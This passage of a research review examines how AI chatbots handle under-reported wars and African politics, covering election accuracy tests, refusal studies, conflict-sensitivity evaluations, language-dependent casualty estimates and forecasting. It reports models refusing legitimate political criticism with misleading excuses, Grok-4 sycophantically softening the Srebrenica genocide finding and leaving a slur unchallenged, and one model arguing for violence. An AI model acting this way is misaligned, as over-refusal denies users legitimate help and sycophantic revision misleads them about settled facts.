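Citations show what a chatbot retrieved, which may differ from what it learned in training. In *What AI chatbots really think about Africa* (2025), Makura, the director of the media advocacy group Africa No Filter, describes her team's informal test of what chatbots had learned. The team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot questions such as which news about Africa they "remembered" most. The answers were overwhelmingly about war, coups and famine. A model can therefore associate a continent with war while having learned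 little about any particular war there. But the test didn't compare Africa with other continents, and a chatbot asked for memorable news about Europe might also mention war first.

### Accuracy on elections in Senegal and Ghana

A reliable source doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the Index did not score accuracy. The closest African evidence on accuracy about recent events is the test on Senegal's November 2024 election, which AfricTivistes ran with Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that promotes democracy. Each chatbot gave 28 answers, half in French and half in Wolof, so the published percentages convert into counts:

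| Chatbot | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Off-topic | No attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 9 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | 6 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Only 30 of the 140 answers were fully correct, and 26% were entirely incorrect. The published error rates for French and Wolof are higher because they include partly correct answers. Copilot gave the most correct answers, but it and ChatGPT-4o gave the most incorrect ones. Gemini gave two answers, both correct, and declined everything else.

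The test's age limits how well its results apply to current chatbots. AfricTivistes' *AI in Elections and the challenge to information integrity* (2025) dates the testing to October 2024, while its *Bots Do Lie* (2025) gives April 2025. October is more plausible because the organisation says elsewhere that it asked the questions before the vote. Its researchers complained that no chatbot could take account of recent events in Senegal. Chatbots that search the web should be better able to do so, but their answers about a war still depend on whether the search finds relevant sources.

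Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots* describes a similar test before Ghana's election in December 2024. Researchers asked four chatbots 11 questions in English, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga, and judged 24% of the answers correct. ChatGPT answered eight of the 11 questions correctly in English and two in Akan. No chatbot gave a correct answer in Ga.

This comparison changes the language but keeps the country, the election and the amount of news about it the same. A person can therefore get much worse answers without living in an under-reported country. However, Claude got nine answers right in both Akan and Dagbani but only six in English. The researchers asked each question once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

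Neither Senegal nor Ghana was at war, and neither test included a European election. Democracy Reporting International has separately asked four chatbots ten questions in each of ten EU languages. Running one set of questions in Europe and Africa in the same week would be a fairer comparison. Election questions are also easier to check than a disputed death toll in northern Mali, because an electoral commission can usually settle the answer.

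### Refusing to criticise governments

Chatbots can also fail people by declining to help. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in Meta's model and nine from other companies. The Board is a group of outside experts who rule on what Meta should allow on Facebook and Instagram. A trust that Meta funded pays for the Board's work, but Meta had no role in the study.

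In March 2026, the researchers sent seven English prompts to the ten models from an Australian internet address. They used four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole, in each of ten places, and repeated every request five times. Of the resulting 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced an answer.

Two of the prompts asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Models refused 34% of these requests when they were about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and 14% when they were about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

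The average hides large differences between models. The Oversight Board discusses both rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

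Three of the eight models show essentially no gap, so a company can avoid one. But a model without a gap can still be unsafe. When asked to argue for violence against the authorities, Gemini 3 Flash did so 46% of the time, more often than any other model.

Models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it couldn't make a flyer criticising Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it made one criticising Donald Trump in all five attempts. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy to a user who was apparently in Australia, where those laws don't apply.

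The study covers only ten places, so something other than speech laws could explain the difference in refusals between the two groups. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism there, compared with 7.5% in the other permissive places. Models may have learned to avoid subjects that people treat as dangerous or disputed, in which case a war could raise refusals too.

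None of the ten places is in Africa or among the 22 countries for which Nemkova calculated an attention ratio. The researchers chose them for their speech laws, not for conflict, so the study is not a test of under-covered wars. Thailand and Cambodia did fight over their border in 2025, but the prompts didn't mention it.

The result of the same test in Burkina Faso is hard to predict. The junta punishes critics, so models might refuse to write a flyer against Traoré. But journalists have written far more about Thailand's royal insult law than about repression in Burkina Faso. If models learned their caution from such articles, they might be more willing to criticise Traoré than the Thai king, and sparse coverage would help the user. Cambodia is a reason to doubt this, since it is probably the least reported of the five restrictive countries, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused every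 request for a flyer against its king.

African specialists who responded to the study expect local users to lose out. In ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*, the technology policy specialist Faith Mpara says there is little online material about Ethiopia's Tigray conflict and Cameroon's Anglophone crisis. She argues that companies base their safety policies on Western ideas of harmful content, so models can easily mistake legitimate African political speech for incitement. Her argument is plausible, but the article does not test it.

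### When a refusal leaves someone unprotected

A test of harmful requests counts every refusal as a success, but someone documenting abuses can make a request that only looks harmful. Suppose a human rights worker in central Mali asks a chatbot to translate statements from twelve survivors of a massacre, put the events in order and draft a complaint that names the commander. A cautious model might refuse because the request contains graphic violence and a serious accusation against a real person.

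Her request also resembles the one Claude refused in the Central African Republic, to name real people as militants. In both cases, a user wants help accusing named people of violence. Telling the two apart requires looking at the evidence, the purpose and who would be in danger afterwards. A model with little information about the war could get either case wrong.

A company that measured only how often its model refuses harmful requests would miss disparities in how often it refuses legitimate ones. For example, a model might refuse 95% of harmful requests about both Ukraine and Mali, but also refuse 5% of legitimate requests about Ukraine and 30% about Mali. The usual safety test would show no difference between the two countries, although legitimate requests about Mali would be refused six times as often. The opposite disparity is also possible. Models may also refuse harmful requests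 less often in African languages, which is a separate problem, and a model could have both.

Refusals also hinder some users more than others. A propaganda network has the staff, money and time to reword a request and try again, as the Russian-backed radio operation in the Central African Republic did. A volunteer with an unreliable phone connection may give up, leaving one fewer account that contradicts the army's.

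Models have some reason to be cautious, since a protest flyer could get someone in Ouagadougou arrested. In the Oversight Board study, 133 of the 232 answers that said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government referred to risk. But people who live under a junta are generally better placed than a chatbot to judge the danger, and a model can still help them while warning of the risk and suggesting they remove names that would identify witnesses.

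AfricTivistes praised Gemini for declining election questions and sending people to reliable sources. Declining can prevent a mistake when a voter asks for information the chatbot may not have, but the human rights worker already has her evidence and needs help writing it up. Sending people elsewhere also works only if a reliable source exists. A Senegalese voter can ask the electoral authorities, but in Burkina Faso the official source on a massacre may be the army accused of it.

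## Controlled comparisons between conflicts

Few researchers have given chatbots the same task about a well-covered war and an under-covered one. The propaganda audits mostly covered Ukraine, and the citation index of African crises included no well-covered war. A few experiments come closer by keeping the task the same and changing the conflict, the language of the question or the country involved. The main experiment comparing wars found nearly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

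### A test built on peacebuilding standards

Conflict sensitivity is a principle from humanitarian work that anyone who acts in a conflict should understand the conflict, work out how their actions will affect it and try not to deepen it. Mary Anderson's book *Do No Harm* (1999) described well-meant aid projects that had made wars worse. The UN and large aid organisations have since turned the principle into written standards.

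Kryshtal (2026), a peacebuilding researcher, turned those standards into a test for chatbots in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* Much of the test concerns false balance. He imagines a journalist who asks a chatbot for background on an unfamiliar region and then, wanting to be fair, asks for the other side's view. If the chatbot gives that view without comment, it presents something an international court has already decided as a matter of opinion. The test also checks for genocide denial and for ethnic slurs that a model leaves unchallenged.

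He ran it with Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic. According to Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, a researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool then generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. Kryshtal started with 15 base scenarios in places such as eastern Congo, South Sudan, Belfast, the Balkans and Myanmar's Rakhine state. Each one also had five variations:

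- **Pressure framing:** the user pushes for a "neutral" or "balanced" account, or says the question is purely academic.
- **Professional role:** the user claims to be a journalist, an aid worker or a policy analyst.
- **Regional context:** the same scenario moves to a different conflict.
- **Temporal framing:** the scenario takes place during the war, after it or in the distant past.
- **Language complexity:** the user's messages contain slurs or coded language.

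That makes 15 × 6 = 90 conversations, each with three turns. An AI judge scored every conversation from 1 (fully conflict-sensitive) to 10 (severely insensitive), and 7 or more counted as a failure. In April 2026 Kryshtal ran all 90 on nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Some configurations are the same model with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

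### Asking for balance

Failure rates ranged from 6% to 47%. The table shows six of the nine configurations. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the failure rate without the 15 pressure conversations.

| Configuration | All 90 conversations | 15 under pressure | Other 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6% | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 20% | 80% | 8% |
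| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 100% | 28% |
| Grok-4 | 47% | 87% | 39% |

The other three were GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning (9%), Claude Sonnet 4 without it (17%) and Grok-3-mini (46%).

When users pressed for balance, five of the nine configurations failed at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek's model with thinking switched on did as well as Claude's in the other 75 conversations, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from the conversations in which users pressed for balance. Claude failed in three of the 15 conversations in which the user claimed a professional role, a weakness that matters because journalists and aid workers are probably among the heaviest users of chatbots in a war zone.

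In one conversation, a user worked with Grok-4 on a research summary about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in 1995. Two international courts have ruled this genocide. The user politely asked for softer wording in small steps. Grok-4 agreed to rename the event, took the word "genocide" out of the title and described the legal finding as one interpretation among several. Kryshtal points out that the authorities in Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia, promote much the same position, and that deniers could cite such a summary as independent support.

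His explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to adjust their answers when a user seems dissatisfied. He hasn't tested it, but other researchers have found the same weakness by another method. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and asked five models to write about them in 11 formats, such as museum labels and newspaper articles. The share of answers that strayed from the factual account was 11% to 32% with neutral prompts and 81% to 97% when the prompt asked for the revisionist version.

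Those higher figures partly measure how often models follow instructions. Someone who asks for a revisionist speech and gets one has not been misled, although their audience may be. Kryshtal's users only ask for balance, and a real user who did the same might not notice that the answer had changed from fact to opinion.

### Ukraine and Gaza came out worst

Models did worst on the most famous wars, the opposite of what we would expect if news coverage protected people. Scenarios about Israel and Palestine had an average score of 5.04 and those about Russia and Ukraine 4.98, the two highest of any region, where higher scores are worse. Scenarios about Rwanda and Africa's Great Lakes were consistently among the best handled. Those about Myanmar were in the worse half for six of the nine configurations.

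This is real evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, but Myanmar and Rwanda make it harder to interpret.

Myanmar has the fewest articles per event of the 22 countries in Nemkova's study, so its poor results fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it. Myanmar was in the worse half in six of the nine configurations. If each configuration had placed it in the better or worse half at random, the chance of at least six such results would be about one in four. Coincidence is even more likely because several of the configurations share an underlying model.

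Rwanda is a poor proxy for an under-covered war because the 1994 genocide is among the most thoroughly documented atrocities in history, with its own UN tribunal and a large body of scholarship. The war in eastern Congo, in the same region, is ongoing and gets little coverage. A good average score for "Rwanda and the Great Lakes" could come entirely from questions about 1994, in which case it would be weak evidence of how a chatbot handles a recent massacre in North Kivu.

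### Does a settled record explain it?

Kryshtal hypothesizes that models learn about older conflicts from scholars and courts, who have largely agreed on what happened, but learn about current wars from the news, which contains competing partisan accounts that the model has to reconcile. If so, heavy coverage can even hurt a model's performance, because many of the accounts disagree.

Rwanda fits this account well. So does Myanmar, since The Gambia's case against it at the International Court of Justice is still open. Other results from the same evaluation fit less well.

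The court record on Srebrenica is as strong as the one on Rwanda, yet Grok-4 abandoned the courts' findings within three turns. More generally, models abandoned correct answers under pressure in cases where courts had already assigned responsibility. A settled record may help a model answer correctly at first, but it doesn't seem to help most models maintain that answer.

The temporal variations also give some evidence against the theory that current wars are harder for models because they are current. Under that theory, models should have failed more often when a scenario was set during the fighting. Kryshtal found low failure rates across these variations, except for the Grok models at 33%, and concluded that most models treat past and present atrocities with similar care. This is only a partial test, since changing the date in a prompt does not change the model's training data about that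 war.

The difference between two generations of OpenAI's small models may be the best clue to what causes the failures. GPT-4o-mini failed 40% of the conversations and GPT-5.4-mini failed 6%. Courts ruled on few wars in the time between the two releases, so the improvement probably came from how OpenAI trained the newer model. The failure rates for April's models may therefore not apply to the models people use now.

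Another possible explanation is that the test was harder for famous wars. Claude Opus 4 wrote the scenarios, and a model trained on far more text about Gaza than about South Sudan can write subtle traps about Gaza, but its traps about South Sudan may be crude and easy to avoid. Kryshtal reviewed the scenarios, but his experience is mainly in Eastern Europe, the South Caucasus and the western Balkans.

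The judge has the same problem. In a scenario about Rakhine state, a user drafting an assessment of humanitarian needs used a slur for the Rohingya and treated their name for themselves as a false claim. Grok-4 did not object to the slur and described Rohingya identity as "a point of contention". The judge could mark this as a failure because the slur is notorious and was included in the test on purpose. If a user in central Mali wrote a local insult for Fulani herders in a report, both the model and the judge might miss it. The conversation would get a good score, so sparse coverage could make the model's responses about an under-covered war look safer than they are.

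### How far to trust the scores

Each variation has 15 conversations, so one conversation moves a model's failure rate by almost seven percentage points. The jump from 20% to 87% under pressure is far too large to be chance. The gap between Claude's 7% and GPT-5.4-mini's 20% is one failure against three, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one model over the other. The regional variation divides its 15 conversations among several conflicts, so a ranking of regions is less reliable than a ranking of models.

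Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. GPT-5.4-mini still got a better overall result, so any bias in the judge's scoring was not enough to put Claude first. When Kryshtal had the judge score the same conversations five times, the scores agreed closely (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Consistent scores can still be wrong, however. He also compared them with scores from peacebuilding professionals, though only some had responded when he reported the results. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels, which is evidence that the tool works in general but not that it is accurate about South Sudan.

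Ortu and colleagues used three AI judges. One rated 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers as non-factual, and another rated 28% of the same answers as non-factual. The judges agreed much more on which models were best and worst, so Kryshtal's ranking of models is probably more reliable than any single percentage in it.

He tested only in English, and his scenarios include few under-reported current wars. None of the regional results he highlights concern the Sahel or Sudan. Comparing Ukraine with Burkina Faso, using the same scenarios, would test the hypothesis much more directly than comparing Ukraine with Rwanda.

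### Advice for peacemakers in Mexico, Sudan and Syria

*AI on the Frontline* (Bussemaker and Freeman, 2025) is a smaller comparison that does include Sudan. Bussemaker and Freeman, who work for the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation, asked six free chatbots for advice on behalf of three people: a Jesuit priest who wants to open talks with a cartel in Mexico, a teacher and activist in Darfur, Sudan, and a Kurdish moderate in the Syrian city of Aleppo. Five IFIT staff scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a second team checked the borderline cases. The scale ran from −50 to 100 and covered ten points of good practice, such as warning of risks and respecting local leadership.

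The average score was 33.5 for Mexico, 23.8 for Sudan and 23.3 for Syria, and all six chatbots did best on Mexico. The Mexican prompt was also more detailed than the other two, which gave the chatbots more information. News coverage is an unlikely explanation, because all three countries are in the middle tier by articles per event. The fairest comparison is between Sudan and Syria, whose prompts were about equally detailed and whose averages are practically the same. Individual chatbots' scores differed a lot between these two countries. Claude scored 13.8 on Sudan and 25.1 on Syria, while Grok scored 32.1 on Sudan and 22.1 on Syria.

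The scores were low everywhere, partly because chatbots hardly ever asked a question before giving advice, regardless of the country. They averaged 0.2 out of 10 on checking the facts of the conflict first. A model that has little information about Darfur could make up for some of that by asking the teacher what is happening there.

IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) repeated the test a year later with the same scenarios. The overall average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1, and Gemini was the only model whose score fell. ChatGPT scored highest with 47, but no model reached the 50 points that IFIT considers a pass.

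Bussemaker and Freeman also considered having AI models do the scoring, but decided against it because the models scored too generously, even with careful instructions. If Kryshtal's judge also scored too generously, his failure rates are too low.

### The same air strike in two languages

A controlled test can also keep the event the same and change the language of the question. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, took 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from a database of conflict deaths. For each strike, they gave GPT-3.5 the date and place and asked how many people had died. They asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic and the Turkish ones in Turkish and Kurdish, 50 times in each language.

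In both conflicts, the model gave lower death tolls when asked in the attacker's language. The tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (give or take 11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (give or take 12). The model was also more likely in the attacker's language to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event. Counting such answers as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50%. The Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" over six times as often as the Arabic ones.

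The higher figures were overestimates. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the Arabic answers with Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, and the reported tolls were much lower and close to those in the database. Their explanation is that GPT-3.5 could not retrieve information about the particular strike from its training, so it gave the toll of a more famous attack or the running total for a whole war.

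When asked about Turkish strikes on Kurds, the model often replied in Turkish that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave. This apparently referred to 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants killed in 2021. The Turkish media covered those killings heavily, but when Steinert and Kazenwadel searched Turkish news for the 50 air strikes, they found a death toll for only one.

This is the most worrying result from these experiments for under-covered wars, because it suggests how sparse reporting leads to wrong answers. The model may describe a better-known attack, perhaps one by the other side, instead of indicating that it lacks the information. A family in northern Burkina Faso that asked about an army drone strike could get an account of a jihadist massacre.

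GPT-3.5 is now very old, and chatbots that search the web can look for a report of the strike. Steinert and Kazenwadel saw the same pattern when they repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict, but that sample is small and GPT-4 is also old. Nobody seems to have tried the test on an African war. Sudan would be a reasonable place to start, using the army's airstrikes and questions in Arabic and the languages of Darfur.

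### One war in 112 languages

A much larger language experiment uses current models, but it measures opinions instead of death tolls. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Ten of the statements take Russia's side and ten take Ukraine's. He asked in 112 languages, ten times each, and calculated a balance:

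balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and negative numbers favour Ukraine. The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, most strongly in Ukrainian (−70), less so in Russian (−45) and least in Sango (−27), the national language of the Central African Republic (CAR).

Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages. The CAR had the most Russia-leaning score, at −38, and Mali was also near that end of the scale. Russian mercenaries have fought in both countries. The scores matched public opinion of Russia, votes at the UN and aid to Ukraine moderately well. He suggests that propaganda may have shaped the models' training data, but he did not trace any through it.

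Another possible explanation for the CAR's score is that models understand Sango poorly. French is the country's other official language, and for the average to be −38, French must score about −49, close to the average for all countries. Sango alone therefore puts the CAR at the top of the list. Very little text exists in Sango, and a model that only half understands the statements will agree with both sides to a similar degree, which pushes the balance towards zero and makes the model look more sympathetic to Russia. Poor comprehension can't explain the scores in Russian or Mandarin, which models understand very well. Chupilkin could check for it by adding pairs of statements with an obvious right answer, about geography for example. If models were also less sure of those in Sango, poor comprehension would be the more likely cause.

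Language does not always matter this much. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which used models to score countries' political history, found in a check on five countries that changing the prompt's language had little effect. The models often wrote out their reasoning in English whatever the prompt's language. By contrast, *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that a model rated the same crisis as more or less urgent depending on the language, while human annotators were consistent overall. An aid group that used such a model to sort calls for help could leave some people waiting because of the language they wrote in.

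These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the task. Thousands of books cover a country's political history, and a model can draw on the English ones whatever the user's language, while a single air strike may appear in a few local reports or in none. Translation also adds some uncertainty. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested political leanings in three languages and could not completely separate the effect of language from that of wording.

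### Whose side of the story

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) varied the countries while keeping the task and language the same. It covers 109 events from 55 historical conflicts between the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, four models received a neutral description and two national viewpoints, then chose one viewpoint, both or neither.

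In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose it 71% of the time, and also chose the American view more often than the Soviet one. The most common answer from the Chinese model Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was that both views were equally correct. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be unbiased hardly changed its answers, but telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time.

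When Salnikov and colleagues swapped the country labels, so that China appeared to hold the American view, models rejected both positions far more often. Llama's rejection rate rose from 26% to 76%. The researchers suggest that the models were confused, but rejecting a viewpoint attributed to the wrong country is arguably correct.

The dataset has only 14 events between the United States and China, so the 81% is 34 answers out of 42. It also leaves out every war in which none of the four powers was a main party, and Salnikov and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks perspectives from the Global South. The dataset's entry on the Korean War has no Korean viewpoint. A model that learned about Mali from French, American and Russian accounts could likewise balance those countries' views perfectly and still leave out what Malians think.

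Other controlled tests also focus on powerful countries. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all eight models it tested gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. This shows that models treat countries differently, but it is unknown how they would advise Chad or Niger.

### What media visibility predicts

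Media coverage seems to be a reasonable guide to whether a model will recognise a particular event, if the coverage is measured for that event and in the language of the question. GPT-3.5 did worst at recognising air strikes when asked in Turkish, and Turkey's press had published almost nothing about them. A national total can hide this kind of gap, because Turkey's press is large overall.

The amount of media coverage a conflict receives is a poor predictor of whether a model will keep giving accurate answers about it. Most of the configurations Kryshtal tested abandoned accurate answers when a user asked for balance, however well documented the atrocity was. The others kept their answers because of how their developers had trained them. A company could therefore fix much of this problem for all conflicts at once through training, without waiting for more reporting from places like the Sahel.

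The fix would still depend on whether the model can identify which facts to defend. It can cite rulings from two courts on Srebrenica, but most massacres in Burkina Faso have not led to a trial, and many have not been independently investigated. A model trained to resist false balance would have to treat the army's denial as either one side of an open question or a lie, and nobody has tested how models handle such cases.

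## Tests of forecasting and classifying violence

Aid agencies have to decide where to send food, tents and staff weeks before people need them. If a model could predict that fighting in eastern Burkina Faso was about to get worse, agencies could move supplies while the roads were still open. Nemkova cites Project Jetson, the UN refugee agency's attempt to predict displacement in Somalia, as an early example of such forecasting.

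Agencies also want models to read reports and label each event as a battle, an attack on civilians or a protest. ACLED's researchers do this by hand, and a model is much cheaper. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, estimates that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, could label 37,709 attacks for about $19.

In both forecasting and classifying violence, a false alarm sends scarce supplies to the wrong place, while a missed warning leaves people without help. The kind of mistake a model makes therefore matters as well as how often it makes one.

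### Forecasting from a country's name

Nemkova asked two models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would exceed 130% of their recent level in a given 30-day period. The prompt gave the country and the dates, but no information about recent events. The test covered the last 30 months of data for each country, for a total of 660 cases. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of them.

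Nemkova scored the answers with three standard measures:

- **Precision** is the share of "yes" answers that were right.
- **Recall** is the share of real escalations that the model predicted.
- **F1** combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect forecaster scores 1.

The seven countries with the least coverage had 53 escalations in 210 cases. A program that always predicted escalation would be right 53 times, a precision of 0.252. It would catch every escalation, a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.252 × 1 ÷ 1.252 = 0.403.

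Llama also scored 0.403, because it answered "yes" all 210 times. An aid worker in Burkina Faso would have received the same warning every month for two and a half years, which would not have helped them decide when to act. In the four countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o answered "no" all 120 times and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

Nemkova compared the models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. It used eleven facts about the previous 30 days, such as how many people had died and whether deaths were rising, but not the country's name.

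| F1 score | Least covered | Middle tier | Most covered | All 660 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

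Nemkova concludes that the models categorize countries instead of forecasting, and that people in under-covered wars get a different kind of AI. The results for individual countries support the first conclusion much better than the second.

### The same answer for Ukraine and Israel

Nemkova's precision and recall figures are detailed enough to work out how Llama answered in each country:

| Llama's answers | Least covered | Middle tier | Most covered |
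|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | All seven countries | Haiti, Mali, Palestine, Sudan, Ukraine | Israel |
| Some of each | None | Ethiopia, Nigeria, Syria | Iran |
| Always "no" | None | Colombia, Lebanon, Mexico | Belarus, Poland |

Llama made the same prediction every month for 18 of the 22 countries, so it was certainly sorting them into categories. But it put Ukraine and Israel in the same category as Burkina Faso. It seems to have classified countries by whether they were at war, not by whether the violence was about to get worse, as the task required. Deaths in Ukraine were so high throughout that they passed the 130% threshold in only three of the 30 months, and Llama wrongly predicted escalation in the other 27.

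The most dangerous errors were on Lebanon, where both models missed all eight escalations. Lebanon has more articles per event than Ukraine, so a lack of coverage is unlikely to explain the misses.

Deaths also escalated more often in the least-covered tier (25% of cases) than in the most-covered one (4%). Always answering "yes" therefore gives an F1 score of 0.403 in the first and 0.080 in the second, so F1 scores are not comparable between tiers. The most-covered tier had only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel, while Belarus and Poland had none. GPT-4o answered "no" to all 120 cases in that tier and was right in 115.

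Recall is easier to compare, and it was higher in the under-covered wars. GPT-4o predicted 32 of 53 escalations in the least-covered tier (60%), 36 of 74 in the middle tier (49%) and none of the five in the most-covered tier. It also gave 113 false alarms in the least-covered tier. *Invisible Conflicts*, another version of the study, reports different figures but the same pattern, with a recall of 0.918 in under-covered wars and 0.231 in the most-covered countries. In under-covered wars GPT-4o mostly erred by warning too often, with exceptions such as Somalia, where it predicted only one of seven escalations.

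The models also probably had no basis for a different answer, because their training data ended partway through the period Nemkova studied and could not have covered the latest fighting. A person who knew only that the country was Mali and the month was June 2025 would probably give the same answer for July.

### What recent data added

The logistic regression scored 0.402 overall, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. But it had a large advantage because its inputs included what had happened in the previous month, so the scores don't show that it would outperform a language model given the same information.

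The formula was also of little use in the least-covered countries, where 34 of its 117 alarms were correct. Picking 117 of the 210 cases at random would catch about 30 escalations on average, so the formula's small advantage could be due to chance. It did much better in the most-covered tier, where it caught all five escalations with 17 false alarms.

Nemkova then added three months of ACLED event counts to each prompt. The models' scores in the least-covered tier fell from 0.403 to 0.342 for Llama and from 0.323 to 0.167 for GPT-4o. Nemkova takes this as evidence that the models misread the data and that supplying more would not help.

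That conclusion is too strong, because the models still had less information than the formula. Their event counts ended before the 30-day period that the formula used, and left out deaths, which the question was about. Nemkova acknowledges both limits and leaves the use of better data to later work.

F1 also makes Llama's decline look worse than it was. Adding the event counts raised the share of its alarms that were correct in the least-covered tier from 25% to 30% (21 of 70), slightly above the formula's share. In Burkina Faso, 10 of its 30 alarms were correct without the counts, compared with 7 of 14 with them. Its F1 for the tier fell because it no longer caught every escalation, and in the DRC it missed all seven. An agency that could respond to only a few alarms might still prefer the version with data.

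GPT-4o did perform worse in this tier. Only 8 of its 43 alarms were correct, fewer than random guessing would produce. But in Myanmar, which had the least coverage per event, it predicted all three escalations with two false alarms.

### Richer evidence and newer forecasters

The same two models behaved quite differently in a later experiment. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave them 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and predictions from other statistical models, then asked whether deaths would escalate in the next two weeks. The test had 62 cases for each of five countries.

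Llama scored 0.427 on Somalia, 0.233 on Sudan, 0.167 on Ukraine, 0.148 on Ethiopia and 0 on Myanmar. Somalia and Myanmar had the best and worst scores, though both are in the least-covered tier. In the earlier study Llama predicted an escalation in Myanmar every month, but in this one it predicted none correctly. GPT-4o answered "no" in almost every case and correctly predicted one of the 65 escalations. Whether a model always answers "yes" or "no" about a war therefore depends heavily on the prompt.

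Nemkova and Indukuri also raised Llama's scores on Myanmar and Ukraine by having it name its main source of uncertainty, then giving it an instruction for handling that problem. If the sources conflicted, for example, it had to compare them one by one. Llama's F1 rose from 0 to 0.353 on Myanmar and from 0.167 to 0.500 on Ukraine. These gains are based on few escalations (Myanmar had eight), and the method brought no clear improvement in 12 other countries. But the gains suggest that better instructions can help in wars with very different levels of coverage.

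Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o are old, and newer systems forecast much better in general. ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts.

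Some of the contest's questions use ACLED data, so its results count against any general claim that language models cannot forecast conflict. But the institute combines the results for those questions with results for questions about share prices and temperatures, and doesn't report Ukraine and Burkina Faso separately.

Many of the ACLED questions may also be easy. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a set in which 20 questions asked whether events of some kind would rise above their average for the past year, and 20 asked whether they would rise more than tenfold. One was about deaths in Finland. A forecaster can do well on the tenfold questions by nearly always predicting no such jump. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) similarly objects that much of ForecastBench tests a few narrow data series.

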